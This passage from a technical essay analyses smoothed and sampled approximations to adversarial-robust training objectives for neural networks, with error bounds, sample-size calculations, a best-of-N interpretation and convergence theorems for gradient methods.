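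In high dimensions this preference for flat peaks is strong. If two isolated peaks inside B have equal height but one has four times the curvature of the other in every direction, the flatter peak gets 2^m times as much mass, a factor of 256 for m = 8. At a positive temperature τ, the flatter peak can even outweigh a narrow peak that is higher by less than mτ log 2. For m = 3072, the dimension of a 32 × 32 colour image, and τ = 0.0001, this limit is 0.21 (own calculation, treating both peaks as quadratic). Smoothed training then mostly uses the broad region of fairly high loss, which may suit noise or natural variation, but an attacker would choose the narrow peak.

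Piat and colleagues state a gradient bound that holds uniformly over a compact set of parameters. Le objects that no such bound can hold in general, because the worst perturbation can switch as θ changes, but adds that their proof establishes convergence at each fixed θ.

The loss θu on B = [−1, 1] confirms the objection (own calculation). Its true maximum is |θ|, which has gradient 1 for every positive θ. The smoothed gradient is coth(θ/τ) − τ/θ. It equals 0.31 at θ = τ, however small τ is, and tends to 0 as θ approaches 0 from above. The largest gradient error is therefore 1 for every τ, and lowering the temperature only narrows the region where the error is large.

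Le proves a weaker statement that does hold uniformly. For small enough τ, every smoothed gradient is close to some subgradient of the true maximum at a *nearby* θ. In the example, 0.31 lies in the subdifferential at θ = 0, which is the interval from −1 to 1, and θ = 0 is only τ away.

### How far the smoothed value lies below the maximum

For a continuum of perturbations, the τ log d bound is useless because d is infinite. Piat and colleagues use the continuity of the loss instead. For τ ≤ 1 they prove

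M − mτ log(1/τ) − ω(τD) ≤ M_τ ≤ M,

where D is the diameter of B and ω(r) is the most that the loss can change over a distance r. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the last term is 2Kετ, since D = 2ε.

The upper bound holds because the entropy charge can only lower the adversary's value. For the same reason M_τ rises steadily as τ falls.

The proof of the lower bound shrinks B towards a worst perturbation u*. Replace each u in B by (1 − τ)u* + τu. Since B is convex, these points form a small copy of B that still lies inside it. The copy has τ^m times the volume of B, and every point in it is within τD of u*, so the loss there is at least M − ω(τD). Ignoring the rest of B gives

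E_B[exp(L/τ)] ≥ τ^m exp((M − ω(τD))/τ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives the bound. The term mτ log(1/τ) arises because the bound relies on a region that fills only a share τ^m of the set.

For the loss u² on [−0.1, 0.1], the true maximum is 0.01 and the bound is fairly tight once τ is small (own calculation).

| τ | Smoothed maximum | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0062 | 0.0465 |
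| 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0029 | 0.0069 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0099 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 |

Le obtains an error of the same order, τ log(1/τ), when smoothing the penalised surrogate with a squared transport cost, without assuming that the data space is bounded.

### The cost of high dimension

At τ = 0.0001, the first term of the bound is 0.007 for m = 8 and 2.8 for m = 3072 (own calculation). The second value is larger than 2.3, the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability, so the bound is too loose to be useful for images at this temperature.

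The bound is loose partly because the proof sets the shrinking factor equal to τ. The same argument works for any factor s between 0 and 1 and bounds the error by mτ log(1/s) + 2Kεs, which can then be minimised over s (own calculation).

But the error itself also grows with m. Suppose the loss is linear with the same slope in each coordinate, B is a box, and the worst perturbation raises the loss by exactly 1. At τ = 0.0001, the smoothed maximum captures 99.4 per cent of this increase when m = 8, but only 42 per cent when m = 3072. In the second case, the true error is 0.58 and the bound with the best s is 0.88. Capturing 99 per cent at m = 3072 would require a τ of about 0.0000005 (own calculation). The temperature has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m because the perturbations that are nearly worst in every coordinate at once occupy a share of the box that shrinks towards zero as m grows.

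The smoothing error and the pointwise proxy's error have the same sign, so for finite q they add up and make the network look safer than it is.

### Why the minimisers converge

Two objectives can be close at each θ and still have minimisers that are far apart. For example, a function could be zero except in a dip of depth 1 that narrows and moves towards a point without ever covering it. The value at each fixed θ tends to zero, but the minimum stays at −1. Γ-convergence is a stronger notion that excludes such dips. In finite dimensions, it means that the region on and above the function's graph converges as a set.

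The error bound gives what is needed here, because it holds for all θ in a compact set with the same right-hand side, h(τ). Write G for the average of M over the data and G_τ for the average of M_τ. If θ_τ minimises G_τ and θ* minimises G, then

G(θ_τ) ≤ G_τ(θ_τ) + h(τ) ≤ G_τ(θ*) + h(τ) ≤ G(θ*) + h(τ).

So the pointwise objective at the smoothed minimiser is within h(τ) of its minimum. Piat and colleagues conclude that the minimum values converge as τ falls to zero and that every limit point of the smoothed minimisers minimises the pointwise objective. If the pointwise objective has only one minimiser, the smoothed minimisers converge to it. Compactness keeps the parameters bounded.

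Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because its gap to the pointwise objective does not depend on τ. However, the theorem applies to global minimisers, which nobody knows how to compute for a deep network.

### Other divergences

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, start from the W_∞ problem, which has the same value as the pointwise one. (Theirs is a different paper from Wang et al.'s work on networks with one hidden layer.) Their adversary chooses a transport plan π that moves no mass further than ε, and pays τ times a φ-divergence between π and a reference plan π0 that spreads the mass at each z uniformly over its neighbourhood:

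max over π { E_π[L(θ, z′)] − τ E_π0[φ(dπ/dπ0)] }.

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and dπ/dπ0 is the density of π relative to π0. Choosing φ(x) = x log x − x + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value is then the average over the data of the smoothed maximum, so the objective of Piat and colleagues is one member of this family.

The only constraint that links the densities at different perturbations of the same z is that they must average 1. A multiplier c for this constraint lets the adversary choose the density at each u separately, and the problem becomes

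E_ρ0[ min over c { c + E_B[ (τφ)*(L(θ, z + u) − c) ] } ],

where (τφ)*(t) is the largest value of tx − τφ(x) over x. Wang and colleagues prove that this dual has the same value as the original for any measurable loss, under a mild condition on conditional distributions. Each data point now needs a minimisation over a single number c, which is convex whatever the shape of the loss.

With the quadratic choice φ(x) = (x² − 1)/2, the density is the positive part of (L − c)/τ. For losses 1, 0.9 and 0 at τ = 0.1, c is 0.8 and the three perturbations have probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0 (own calculation). The entropic weights are similar but never reach zero. The quadratic version takes more computation because c has no closed form and requires a bisection search. Wang and colleagues consider it more stable at small τ, where exponentials of loss/τ can cause numerical errors. Subtracting the largest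 sampled loss before exponentiating prevents overflow in the entropic version.

Another choice sets φ to zero for densities up to 1/α and to infinity above. The result is the average over the worst fraction α of perturbations for any τ, so lowering τ never recovers the maximum. Wang and colleagues prove that the result approaches the maximum as τ falls if φ grows at most linearly, or if it grows faster but is finite for every non-negative density. They also try φ(x) = |x − 1| and φ(x) = max(0, x − 1), but the formulas for these contain the true maximum, which smoothing was meant to avoid computing. They recommend the entropic and quadratic choices.

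### What the ratio of radius to temperature decides

Wang and colleagues also work out what the smoothed objective adds to the ordinary loss when ε and τ are both small. For a smooth loss, the added term depends on how fast ε and τ shrink relative to each other.

If ε/τ grows without bound, the premium is ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient. This is the pointwise premium from the previous section, so smoothing makes no difference to first order.

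If ε/τ tends to zero, the premium becomes

(ε²/(2τφ″(1))) × average over z of Var_b[∇_z L(θ, z)·b],

with b uniform on the unit ball. The penalty is then on the variance of the slope in random directions instead of the slope in the worst one. The theorem gives the error only as small compared with ε, and this term is itself small compared with ε. But the expansion in the proof leaves an error of order ε², which is smaller than the term by a factor of order τ, so the formula is informative after all (own calculation).

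If ε/τ tends to a constant between these extremes, the premium interpolates between the two penalties. For the entropic choice, the premium is the average over the data of τ log E_b[exp((ε/τ)∇_z L·b)].

A linear loss of slope g in one dimension shows how wide the transition is. I calculated the percentages, which are shares of the pointwise premium εg.

| εg/τ | Smoothed premium | Gradient-norm formula | Variance formula |
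|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 17% |
| 10 | 70% | 100% | 167% |
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 1,667% |

The ratio ε/τ alone can mislead in high dimensions. For the linear loss on 3,072 coordinates, a radius of 8/255 and τ = 0.0001 give ε/τ = 314, which seems large enough for smoothing to make no difference. But each coordinate adds only 1/3072 to the loss, and the relevant ratio is that contribution divided by τ, which is 3.3. The smoothed premium is therefore the 42 per cent found above (own calculation). A temperature that is practically zero for a table of eight features can thus remove more than half of the adversary's effect on an image.

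## How many random samples does the smoothed objective need?

The smoothed maximum requires no search, but it requires an average over every perturbation in B. That average cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so Piat and colleagues estimate it from randomly sampled perturbations.

### The estimate and its gradient

Draw N perturbations u_1, …, u_N independently and uniformly from B. The sampled value is

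M_τ,N(θ, z) = τ log( (1/N) Σ_k exp(L(θ, z + u_k)/τ) ),

and its gradient is

∇_θ M_τ,N(θ, z) = Σ_k p_k ∇_θ L(θ, z + u_k), with p_k = exp(L(θ, z + u_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(L(θ, z + u_j)/τ).

The weights p_k are the softmax of the sampled losses divided by τ, so they are positive and add up to 1. With four samples whose losses are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ = 0.1, the sampled value is 0.39, between the average loss of 0.3 and the largest loss of 0.5. The first sample gets 78 per cent of the weight in the gradient and the last gets 1 per cent (own calculation).

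Each data point requires N evaluations of the network. With a batch of 100 points and N = 150,000, one training step takes 15 million evaluations (own calculation), though they can run in parallel because they do not depend on each other.

### Where the exponential comes from

Let S be the average of exp(L/τ) over B and S_N its average over the N samples. The sampling error is then

M_τ,N − M_τ = τ log(S_N/S).

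Piat and colleagues bound it in two steps. Since log(1 + t) ≤ t, the size of log(S_N/S) is at most |S_N − S| divided by the smaller of S_N and S. Neither can be smaller than exp(L_min/τ), where L_min is the lowest loss under consideration. The numerator is the error of an ordinary sample average, whose expected size is at most the standard deviation of one term divided by √N, and that standard deviation is at most exp(L_max/τ). Together these give

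E|M_τ,N − M_τ| ≤ τ exp(Δ/τ)/√N,

where Δ = L_max − L_min is the loss range. The exponential is the ratio of the largest possible term to the smallest. The proof treats the numerator as if every loss were at the top of the range and the denominator as if every loss were at the bottom.

The bound applies to one θ at a time. If training uses the same perturbations throughout, θ depends on them, so the bound has to hold for all θ at once. Piat and colleagues achieve this by covering the parameter set with small balls and bounding the error at every centre. The main term of the resulting bound is τ exp(Δ/τ) √((p + t) log N/(2N)), where p is the number of parameters. The bound fails with probability at most 2N^(−t).

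The expected error in the gradient is at most 2C exp(Δ/τ)/√N, where C is the largest norm of ∇_θ L. This bound has no factor of τ in front, so it grows even faster as the temperature falls.

Le proves that, for any fixed temperature, the sampled values and gradients approach the smoothed ones uniformly over a compact parameter set as the number of samples grows, even if the data space is unbounded. The theorem guarantees that some number of samples is enough, but it doesn't give that number.

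### Lowering the temperature as samples are added

For the smoothed objective to approach the pointwise objective, τ has to fall to zero while N grows fast enough to offset the growth of the exponential. Piat and colleagues propose two schedules for this.

The first schedule is τ = 1/(κ log N). The exponential then becomes N^(κΔ), so the sampling term vanishes if κΔ is below 1/2. They give a rate of 1/log N for the remaining smoothing error, although their own smoothing bound contains the term mτ log(1/τ), which adds a factor of log log N. This schedule requires knowing Δ, which depends on the set of parameters that training may reach.

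The second schedule, τ = c/log log N for any c > 0, does not require knowing Δ because the exponential is only a power of log N. However, its error shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/log log N.

Under both schedules, τ shrinks extremely slowly as N grows. With Δ = 1 and κ = 0.4, the first schedule gives τ = 0.21 for N = 150,000 and 0.09 for N = 10^12, and it reaches 0.01 only at about 10^109 samples. With c = 1, the second schedule gives 0.40 and 0.30 for the same two values of N, and the number of samples needed to reach τ = 0.1 would have more than 9,500 digits (own calculation).

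The objective needs even more samples if the smoothing bound must also be small. For m = 8, that bound falls below 0.1 when the temperature τ is lowered to about 0.002. At that temperature and Δ = 1, keeping the sampling bound below 0.1 takes more than 10^400 samples (own calculation). Piat and colleagues say that the slow rates reflect how hard it is to approximate the maximum without assuming that the loss is smooth. They add that more refined integration methods might do better but would probably need more computation.

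### How much of the bound is real?

With Δ = 1, τ = 0.1 and a target error of 0.01, the bound requires √N ≥ 0.1 × e^10/0.01, or about 220,000, so N must be at least about 5 × 10^10 for a single θ. For a guarantee over all θ with 44,000 parameters, the size of the network in Piat and colleagues' experiments, the main term alone requires N to be about 4 × 10^16. At τ = 0.0001, the temperature in those experiments, exp(Δ/τ) is about 10^4343 and the bound is uninformative for any practical N, because the error can never exceed Δ (own calculation).

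The bound is pessimistic even for the worst possible loss. For large N, the error depends on the variance of exp(L/τ) divided by its squared mean. If exp(L/τ) lies between 1 and R = e^10, this ratio is at most (R − 1)²/(4R), or about 5,500. It reaches this maximum only when about 1/22,000 of B has the highest loss and the rest has the lowest. Even then, about 550,000 samples reduce the standard error to 0.01. If the loss instead rises linearly from 0 to 1 across an interval, 400 samples give the same standard error (own calculation).

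So the number of samples actually needed depends heavily on the shape of the loss. In the worst case, the standard error still grows exponentially with Δ/τ, but with half the exponent. It is at most about τ exp(Δ/(2τ))/(2√N) once N is large enough for the approximation to hold.

One could also replace Δ by the range of the loss within B for the given data point, which is at most 2Kε if the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. Setting τ equal to this local range reduces the exponential to e ≈ 2.7. But for a linear loss in one dimension, the smoothed maximum at that temperature captures only 8 per cent of the pointwise premium (own calculation). Temperatures high enough to keep the bound small also bring the objective close to training with random noise.

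A theorem on importance sampling gives a sharper count. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. M_τ,N does this with uniform draws and the Gibbs distribution μ_τ as the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that roughly exp(KL(μ_τ, uniform)) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the logarithm of the density is concentrated around its mean. With far fewer samples, S_N is very likely to be well below S. Their result also covers weighted averages like those in the sampled gradient.

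For the loss that rises evenly across an interval, the count is only 4 at τ = 0.1, and accuracy improves with samples beyond that. The linear loss from the previous section has equal slopes in all coordinates of a box, and its worst perturbation raises the loss by 1. At τ = 0.0001, the count for this loss is about 5 × 10^23 when m = 8 and about 10^1180 when m = 3072 (own calculation).

A count based on the variance would be higher still, about 10^1579 in the last case. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the variance-based count is never below the Kullback-Leibler count and can exceed it without limit.

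These counts are for estimating S accurately, but estimating the loss value takes fewer samples. If S_N is too small by a factor of a thousand, M_τ,N is too low by τ log 1000, which is only 0.0007 at τ = 0.0001. At such a temperature, the value depends almost entirely on whether any of the samples has a high loss.

### At low temperature, the best of N

The average of N positive numbers is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by N. Applied to the exponentials, this gives

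max_k L(θ, z + u_k) − τ log N ≤ M_τ,N(θ, z) ≤ max_k L(θ, z + u_k).

The sampled value is therefore always within τ log N of the largest sampled loss. Piat and colleagues give N as 150,000 in their table of settings and as 500,000 in the text. With τ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.0012 or 0.0013 (own calculation), so the method in effect draws N random perturbations and trains on the worst one.

The gradient behaves the same way. For the linear loss with m = 8, the best and second-best of 150,000 samples differ by about 0.025 on average, or 250τ, so a single perturbation almost completely determines the gradient (own calculation).

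This complicates the argument for smoothing. Piat and colleagues reject the simpler approach of drawing N points and maximising over them because its error shrinks only like N^(−1/m), the same rate that ruled out a fixed set of candidate points for the distributional problem. Yet at the temperature they use, their estimate is within about 0.001 of the value the simpler approach gives. Smoothing makes the objective differentiable in θ, which their convergence theory needs, but it does not bring the samples closer to the worst perturbation.

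The best-of-N reading explains an experimental result that would be unexpected from the error bound alone. Piat and colleagues trained networks with several values of τ and N, with ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm, and estimated each network's worst-case test loss from a million perturbations. Lower temperatures and more samples both reduced this loss. As τ falls at a fixed N, the sampled value rises towards the highest of the N sampled losses and stops there, even though the bound suggests that the sampling error soon becomes uncontrollable.

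Picking the highest-loss perturbation from N random ones gives its own modest guarantee. If a share s of B has a loss of at least ℓ, all N samples miss this region with probability (1 − s)^N. With N = 150,000, there is therefore a 99 per cent probability that the highest sampled loss matches or exceeds the loss on all but 0.003 per cent of B (own calculation). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) aims for a similar property by minimising the loss over a neighbourhood that contains all but a chosen fraction of the random perturbations of each data point. This is a sensible target for random disturbances, but an attacker will look for perturbations in the excluded fraction.

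The sampled losses don't show whether the samples have missed a region of very high loss. If such a region fills a millionth of B, 150,000 samples have an 86 per cent chance of missing it entirely (own calculation). Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise caution against judging convergence by the variance observed in the sample.

### What dimension does to the best sample

The same linear loss shows how much a random search misses. The loss rises by the average of u_j/ε over the m coordinates of u. Each coordinate ranges from −ε to ε, so the maximum rise is 1.

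For m = 8, the perturbations that come within s of this maximum occupy a corner of the cube with a fraction (4s)^8/8! of its volume, for s up to 0.25. Setting this fraction to 1/150,000 gives s = 0.21, so the best sample typically reaches about 79 per cent of the true maximum.

For m = 3072, the average of so many independent coordinates is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(3 × 3072) = 1/96. The best of 150,000 draws is about 4.4 standard deviations above zero, which is about 5 per cent of the true maximum. Drawing more samples helps little, as the following table shows (own calculation).

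| Samples N | m = 8 | m = 784 | m = 3072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 10^6 | 83.3% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| 10^9 | 92.9% | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| 10^12 | 97.0% | 14.5% | 7.3% |

Reaching half of the maximum at m = 3072 would take more than 10^500 samples. Piat and colleagues chose a data set with eight input features partly to keep the sampling feasible.

At τ = 0.0001, the smoothed maximum captured 99.4 per cent of the increase with m = 8 features, so almost all of the shortfall there comes from sampling. With m = 3072 coordinates it captured 42 per cent, so smoothing accounts for 58 percentage points of the shortfall and sampling for a further 38.

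Equal slopes are an unfavourable case for random search. If only one pixel affected the loss, the best of 150,000 samples would come close to the maximum in any dimension. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, work out how the general result depends on the weights of a linear classifier. They divide the size of noise that makes the classifier err on a given small share of random draws by the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it err. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the result is of the order ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2, where w is the weight vector, ‖w‖_1 the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖w‖_2 their Euclidean norm. This ratio of norms is √m for equal weights and 1 for a single non-zero weight.

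For weights in a random direction, the ratio is close to 0.8√m in high dimensions. In the example with m = 3072, the best sample would then reach about 6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 5 per cent for equal weights (own calculation), so equal weights are close to typical.

Earlier, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, uniform random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cause errors in 1 per cent of draws.

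Franceschi and colleagues prove a similar result for any classifier, including a nonlinear one such as a deep network, whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the boundary point closest to the image. They tested the prediction on VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, with 200 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they increased the noise until 1.5 per cent of random draws changed the label. The prediction was accurate for all the noise shapes they tried. They estimated the smallest adversarial perturbation with a heuristic attack, which can only overstate it, so the true ratio may be larger than they measured.

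### What a gradient adds, and what it cannot promise

On the linear loss, a gradient attack finds the exact maximum in one step in any dimension. The gradient contains the slope in every coordinate, so the attack can move each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A random sample gives only one number, the loss at a point where about half the coordinates have moved the wrong way. One gradient takes about as much compute as a few evaluations of the network and does better here than 10^12 random samples.

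The advantage depends on the slope at the current point being a good guide to the rest of B. Let B be the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose the loss rises gently to the left of 0, reaching 0.1 at −1, while to the right it falls steadily until 0.8 and then has a peak of height 1 between 0.8 and 1. PGD started at 0 moves left and ends at −1, so it never finds the peak, however many steps it takes. Fifty random samples have a 99.5 per cent chance of landing on the peak at least once (own calculation).

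Piat and colleagues avoid PGD because it is not guaranteed to find a network's worst perturbation. Random sampling converges to the maximum for any continuous loss, but for images it would take far more samples than any computer could evaluate. One can also combine the two methods by starting PGD from several random points, or by running both and keeping the higher loss.

### Every approximation errs in the same direction

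For a fixed θ and fresh random perturbations, the quantities defined so far are ordered:

expected sampled value ≤ smoothed maximum ≤ pointwise objective ≤ distributional objective,

with the first three averaged over the training points. Only the first inequality is new. It holds because the logarithm is concave, so the expected value of log S_N is at most log S.

A sampled value may exceed the smoothed maximum, but it can never exceed the pointwise maximum, because no sampled loss does. The sampled objective at the end of training is therefore always a lower bound on the distributional risk of the trained network, not just on average.

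The three errors cannot cancel. In the earlier example with uneven gradient norms, the pointwise premium was 0.29ε and the W_2 premium was 0.64ε. If the loss were linear, with the same slope in each of 3,072 pixels, the best of 150,000 samples would reach about 4.5 per cent of the pointwise premium, or 0.013ε. That is 2 per cent of the W_2 premium (own calculation).

Training can widen the gap further. In one version of their algorithm, Piat and colleagues draw the N perturbations once and reuse them for every data point and every step. The parameters can then overfit to these perturbations, just as they can overfit to training data, and become less robust to perturbations outside the set.

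A low sampled loss may mean that the network is robust or that the samples missed its weaknesses. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound, such as the dual bound with exact or overestimated surrogates. Evaluating the trained network on new perturbations removes the effect of adapting to those used in training, but the result is still a lower bound.

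## What does gradient descent on the proxy converge to?

The errors discussed so far are in the objective's value at fixed parameters. Training also needs a direction in which to change the parameters, and the pointwise objective does not have a gradient everywhere. Nobody can compute global minimisers for deep networks, so the convergence theorems for these methods only guarantee convergence to a critical point.

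### Kinks and critical points

Suppose that the only data point is 0, the perturbation u can be any number in [−1, 1], and the loss is (θ − u)². For each fixed u, the loss is smooth in θ. The worst perturbation is −1 if θ is positive and 1 if θ is negative. The largest loss is therefore (1 + |θ|)², and its slope jumps from −2 to 2 at θ = 0, where the worst perturbation changes sign (own calculation).

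At such a kink, the Clarke subdifferential again replaces the gradient. Its members, the Clarke subgradients, are the limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits. In the example, the subdifferential at 0 is the interval [−2, 2], and elsewhere it contains only the ordinary slope. A point is critical if zero is one of its Clarke subgradients, so θ = 0 is critical, and here also the minimum.

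The slope does not become small as θ approaches this minimum. At θ = 0.01 it is still 2.02, and gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.01 jumps back and forth across 0 without getting closer (own calculation). Convergence therefore requires shrinking step sizes.

The function −|θ| also has a critical point at 0, although moving in either direction lowers its value. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) note in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* that the expected maximum of losses that are smooth in θ cannot have such a downward kink. At a critical point of such an objective, no direction gives a first-order decrease, but the point may still be a saddle point or a smooth local maximum.

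### Descent with an exact inner solver

Let G(θ) again be the pointwise objective. In the first algorithm of Piat and colleagues, each step draws a random minibatch, finds a worst perturbation u_i for every data point z_i in it, and sets

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_k × (minibatch average of ∇_θ L(θ_k, z_i + u_i)).

Ordinary adversarial training makes the same update with whatever perturbation PGD returns.

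The step sizes η_k must add up to infinity, so that the method can travel any distance, and must shrink faster than 1/log k, so that the minibatch noise averages out. A step size of 1/√k satisfies both conditions. The theorem also assumes a compact data space, a loss whose gradient in θ varies continuously with θ and the input, and parameters that stay bounded during training. Then, with probability 1, every limit point of the parameters is a critical point of G, and the values G(θ_k) converge. The parameters may keep drifting among critical points with the same value of G without converging.

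The schedule in Piat and colleagues' own experiment does not meet the first condition. They start the step size at 0.01 and divide it by ten every 300 passes through the data, so the step sizes add up to no more than about 350 however long training lasts (own calculation).

### Tame losses, and why ReLU falls outside the theorem

The theorem also assumes that the loss is definable, or "tame". The simplest definable functions have graphs described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A larger class also allows exponentials and logarithms, and it covers the usual networks and losses. The definition excludes functions such as sin(1/t), which oscillates infinitely often as t approaches 0.

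The proof compares the sequence of parameters with a continuous path that always moves against a subgradient of G. Definability guarantees two properties that this argument needs. First, G decreases along the path at the rate given by its subgradients, which can fail for an irregular function with kinks. Second, the values of G at its critical points do not fill an interval. If they did, the noise could carry the parameters from one critical point to another with a higher value.

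A ReLU network is definable, but its gradient in θ jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. Piat and colleagues therefore use ELU, whose slope is continuous. The hyperbolic tangent would also qualify.

Kinks in θ matter because adding subgradients of two functions does not always give a subgradient of their sum. The functions |θ| and θ − |θ| sum to θ, which has slope 1 everywhere and so no critical point. But at θ = 0 each function has 0 as a subgradient, so a method that adds subgradients could stop there (own calculation). Other generalised gradients do add correctly, but Piat and colleagues describe their behaviour under an inner maximisation as an open problem.

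### When the inner solver is only nearly exact

An inner solver that finds almost the largest loss may still return a gradient that is far from every subgradient. Liu and colleagues construct an example with two parameters and perturbations between −1 and 1. At θ = (0, 0), every perturbation of size at least 1/2 gives the maximum loss of 1, with gradient (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The perturbation 0 gives a loss of 1 − h, where h can be arbitrarily small, but its gradient is (0, 1), which is at distance 1 from the subdifferential. Solving the inner problem to a tolerance of h therefore does not bound the error in the gradient.

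Smoothing reduces the error only when τ is small compared with h. With h = 0.01, the second component of Liu and colleagues' sampled gradient is 0.33 at τ = 0.01 and 0.006 at τ = 0.001, while the correct value is 0.

The misleading gradient, (0, 1), is the exact gradient of the pointwise maximum at θ = (0, h), which is only h away (own calculation).

### Fixed temperature, fixed samples

Piat and colleagues' second algorithm replaces the inner solver with the sampled smoothed maximum. It draws N perturbations before training, keeps them and τ fixed, and updates θ with the minibatch average of ∇_θ M_τ,N(θ_k, z_i). Under the same step-size conditions, if the parameters stay bounded, all their limit points are critical points of the sampled objective.

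A further theorem relates these points to the pointwise objective. With probability at least 1 − 4N^(−t), the distance from zero to the nearest averaged subgradient of G is at most

4C exp(Δ/τ) √(2(p + t) log N / N) + ψ(τ)

plus a smaller sampling term, where C is the largest norm of ∇_θ L and p the number of parameters. The term ψ(τ) is the smoothing error in the gradient. Piat and colleagues say that it vanishes as τ falls, but they have no general rate for it.

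This bound, like the one on the sampled value, requires an impractical number of samples. With 44,000 parameters, Δ = 1 and τ = 0.1, N must exceed about 2.6 × 10^16 for the displayed sampling term to fall below C, the largest norm a subgradient can have (own calculation).

The term ψ(τ) is also the uniform bound that Le disputes, and the earlier counterexample affects where training ends. Subtracting 0.31θ from the counterexample's loss θu, with u in [−1, 1], gives the pointwise objective |θ| − 0.31θ, which has its minimum at 0. The smoothed objective has its minimum at about θ = τ, where the slope of the pointwise objective is 0.69. Lowering τ brings this point closer to 0 but leaves the slope at 0.69 (own calculation). The algorithm can therefore end close to a critical point but where the subgradients are not small, contrary to the theorem.

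### Falling temperature, growing samples

To reach critical points of G itself, τ must fall and N must grow during training. How fast they may do so depends on Δ, and therefore on which parameters training will visit. Piat and colleagues' third algorithm avoids this circularity by fixing a convex compact set Ξ beforehand and projecting the parameters back into it after every step:

θ_{k+1} = projection onto Ξ of { θ_k − η_k × (minibatch average of ∇_θ M_τ_k,N_k(θ_k, z_i)) }.

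The algorithm draws new perturbations at every step. The step sizes must still add up to infinity, but their squares must now have a finite sum, so 1/k qualifies and 1/√k does not. The samples must satisfy

exp(Δ/τ_k)/√N_k → 0 as τ_k → 0.

With probability 1, every limit point of the iterates θ_k is then critical for the problem of minimising G over Ξ, and the values G(θ_k) converge. A critical point on the boundary of Ξ may still have descent directions, provided they all lead out of Ξ.

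The proof uses the same disputed bound, but the conclusion holds without it. As θ_k approaches a limit and τ_k falls to zero, the smoothed gradients approach the subdifferential at that limit, which is enough to prove the conclusion (own calculation).

The number of parameters p does not appear in the condition, because the new perturbations are independent of the current θ. However, N must still grow faster than exp(2Δ/τ). With Δ = 1, this exponential is about 5 × 10^8 at τ = 0.1 and 2 × 10^17 at τ = 0.05. With Δ = 2.3, the cross-entropy loss of uniform guessing among ten classes, it is about 10^20 at τ = 0.1 (own calculation).

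A logarithmic schedule such as N_k = k and τ_k = 3Δ/log k satisfies the condition with little computation, but τ again falls very slowly. With Δ = 1, τ would still be 0.25 (own calculation) after about 157,000 steps, the length of Piat and colleagues' training runs. In their experiments, they ran the second algorithm, at τ = 0.0001, so they did not test the algorithm with the strongest theorem.

### A critical point can be useless

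None of these theorems limits the value of G at the point that training reaches. For example, an ELU network with every weight and bias set to zero gives the same output for all inputs, so no perturbation changes the loss. If the network is trained on ten equally common classes, the gradient with respect to its parameters is also zero. The hidden units all output 0, so changing the last layer's weights has no effect, and the last layer's zero weights cancel any change in earlier layers. The output biases are already optimal for equally common classes. These parameters are therefore a critical point of the pointwise objective at every radius, yet the network misclassifies 90 per cent of unperturbed inputs (own calculation).

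Training from random weights would probably not end there, but the theorems do not rule it out. Evidence of robustness has to come from evaluating or certifying the trained network.

### A framework with convergence rates

Liu and colleagues' smoothing framework applies to objectives that are the expected value of a maximum, including the pointwise objective and the dual of the distributional objective. For the dual, the method trains γ together with θ, so the user can set the radius ε directly.

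The paper's theory requires a bounded range for γ. The paper proves that the best multiplier is at most K/ε^(q−1), up to a constant that depends on the norm. A move of length r raises the loss by at most Kr and incurs a penalty of γr^q. When q is above 1 and γ is above this limit, every move that raises the penalised loss is shorter than ε, so the moves don't use the full Wasserstein radius and a lower γ gives a better bound.

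The loss must have a bounded, Lipschitz gradient in θ and change at a bounded rate with the input. It need not be concave or even differentiable in the input. The step size is proportional to τ because the curvature of the smoothed objective can grow like 1/τ.

The finite-time guarantee uses Goldstein stationarity, which allows for the nearby-point effect in the earlier examples. A point is (r, s)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of subgradients at points within distance r has norm at most s. The minimum at θ = τ in the tilted example satisfies this with r = τ and s = 0. Liu and colleagues prove that training reaches an (s, s)-Goldstein stationary point, in expectation, after about s^(−4) steps and s^(−6) sampled data points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many steps and 64 times as many samples. If training runs in stages with τ =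 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every limit point of the stage results is critical with probability 1.

These counts exclude the computation needed to average over perturbations. The theorem assumes that an estimate of the smoothed gradient with a prescribed accuracy is available for each data point. One proposed estimator samples uniformly from the perturbations whose loss is within a set margin of the maximum. For a deep network, finding those perturbations is the original search problem, so the framework still requires the exponential computation but assumes its result is available.

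### Five hidden neurons

Liu and colleagues test the method on W_∞ regression, using a network with one hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. They train on three small data sets for 250 epochs, with a perturbation radius of 0.25 in the maximum norm. The table shows the training time and the mean squared error on test data with random noise added.

| Method | Space GA | MG | BodyFat |
|---|---|---|---|
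| Smoothing with falling τ | 0.214 (37 s) | 0.351 (20 s) | 0.043 (11 s) |
| SDRO, here with fixed τ | 0.214 (289 s) | 0.351 (163 s) | 0.043 (90 s) |
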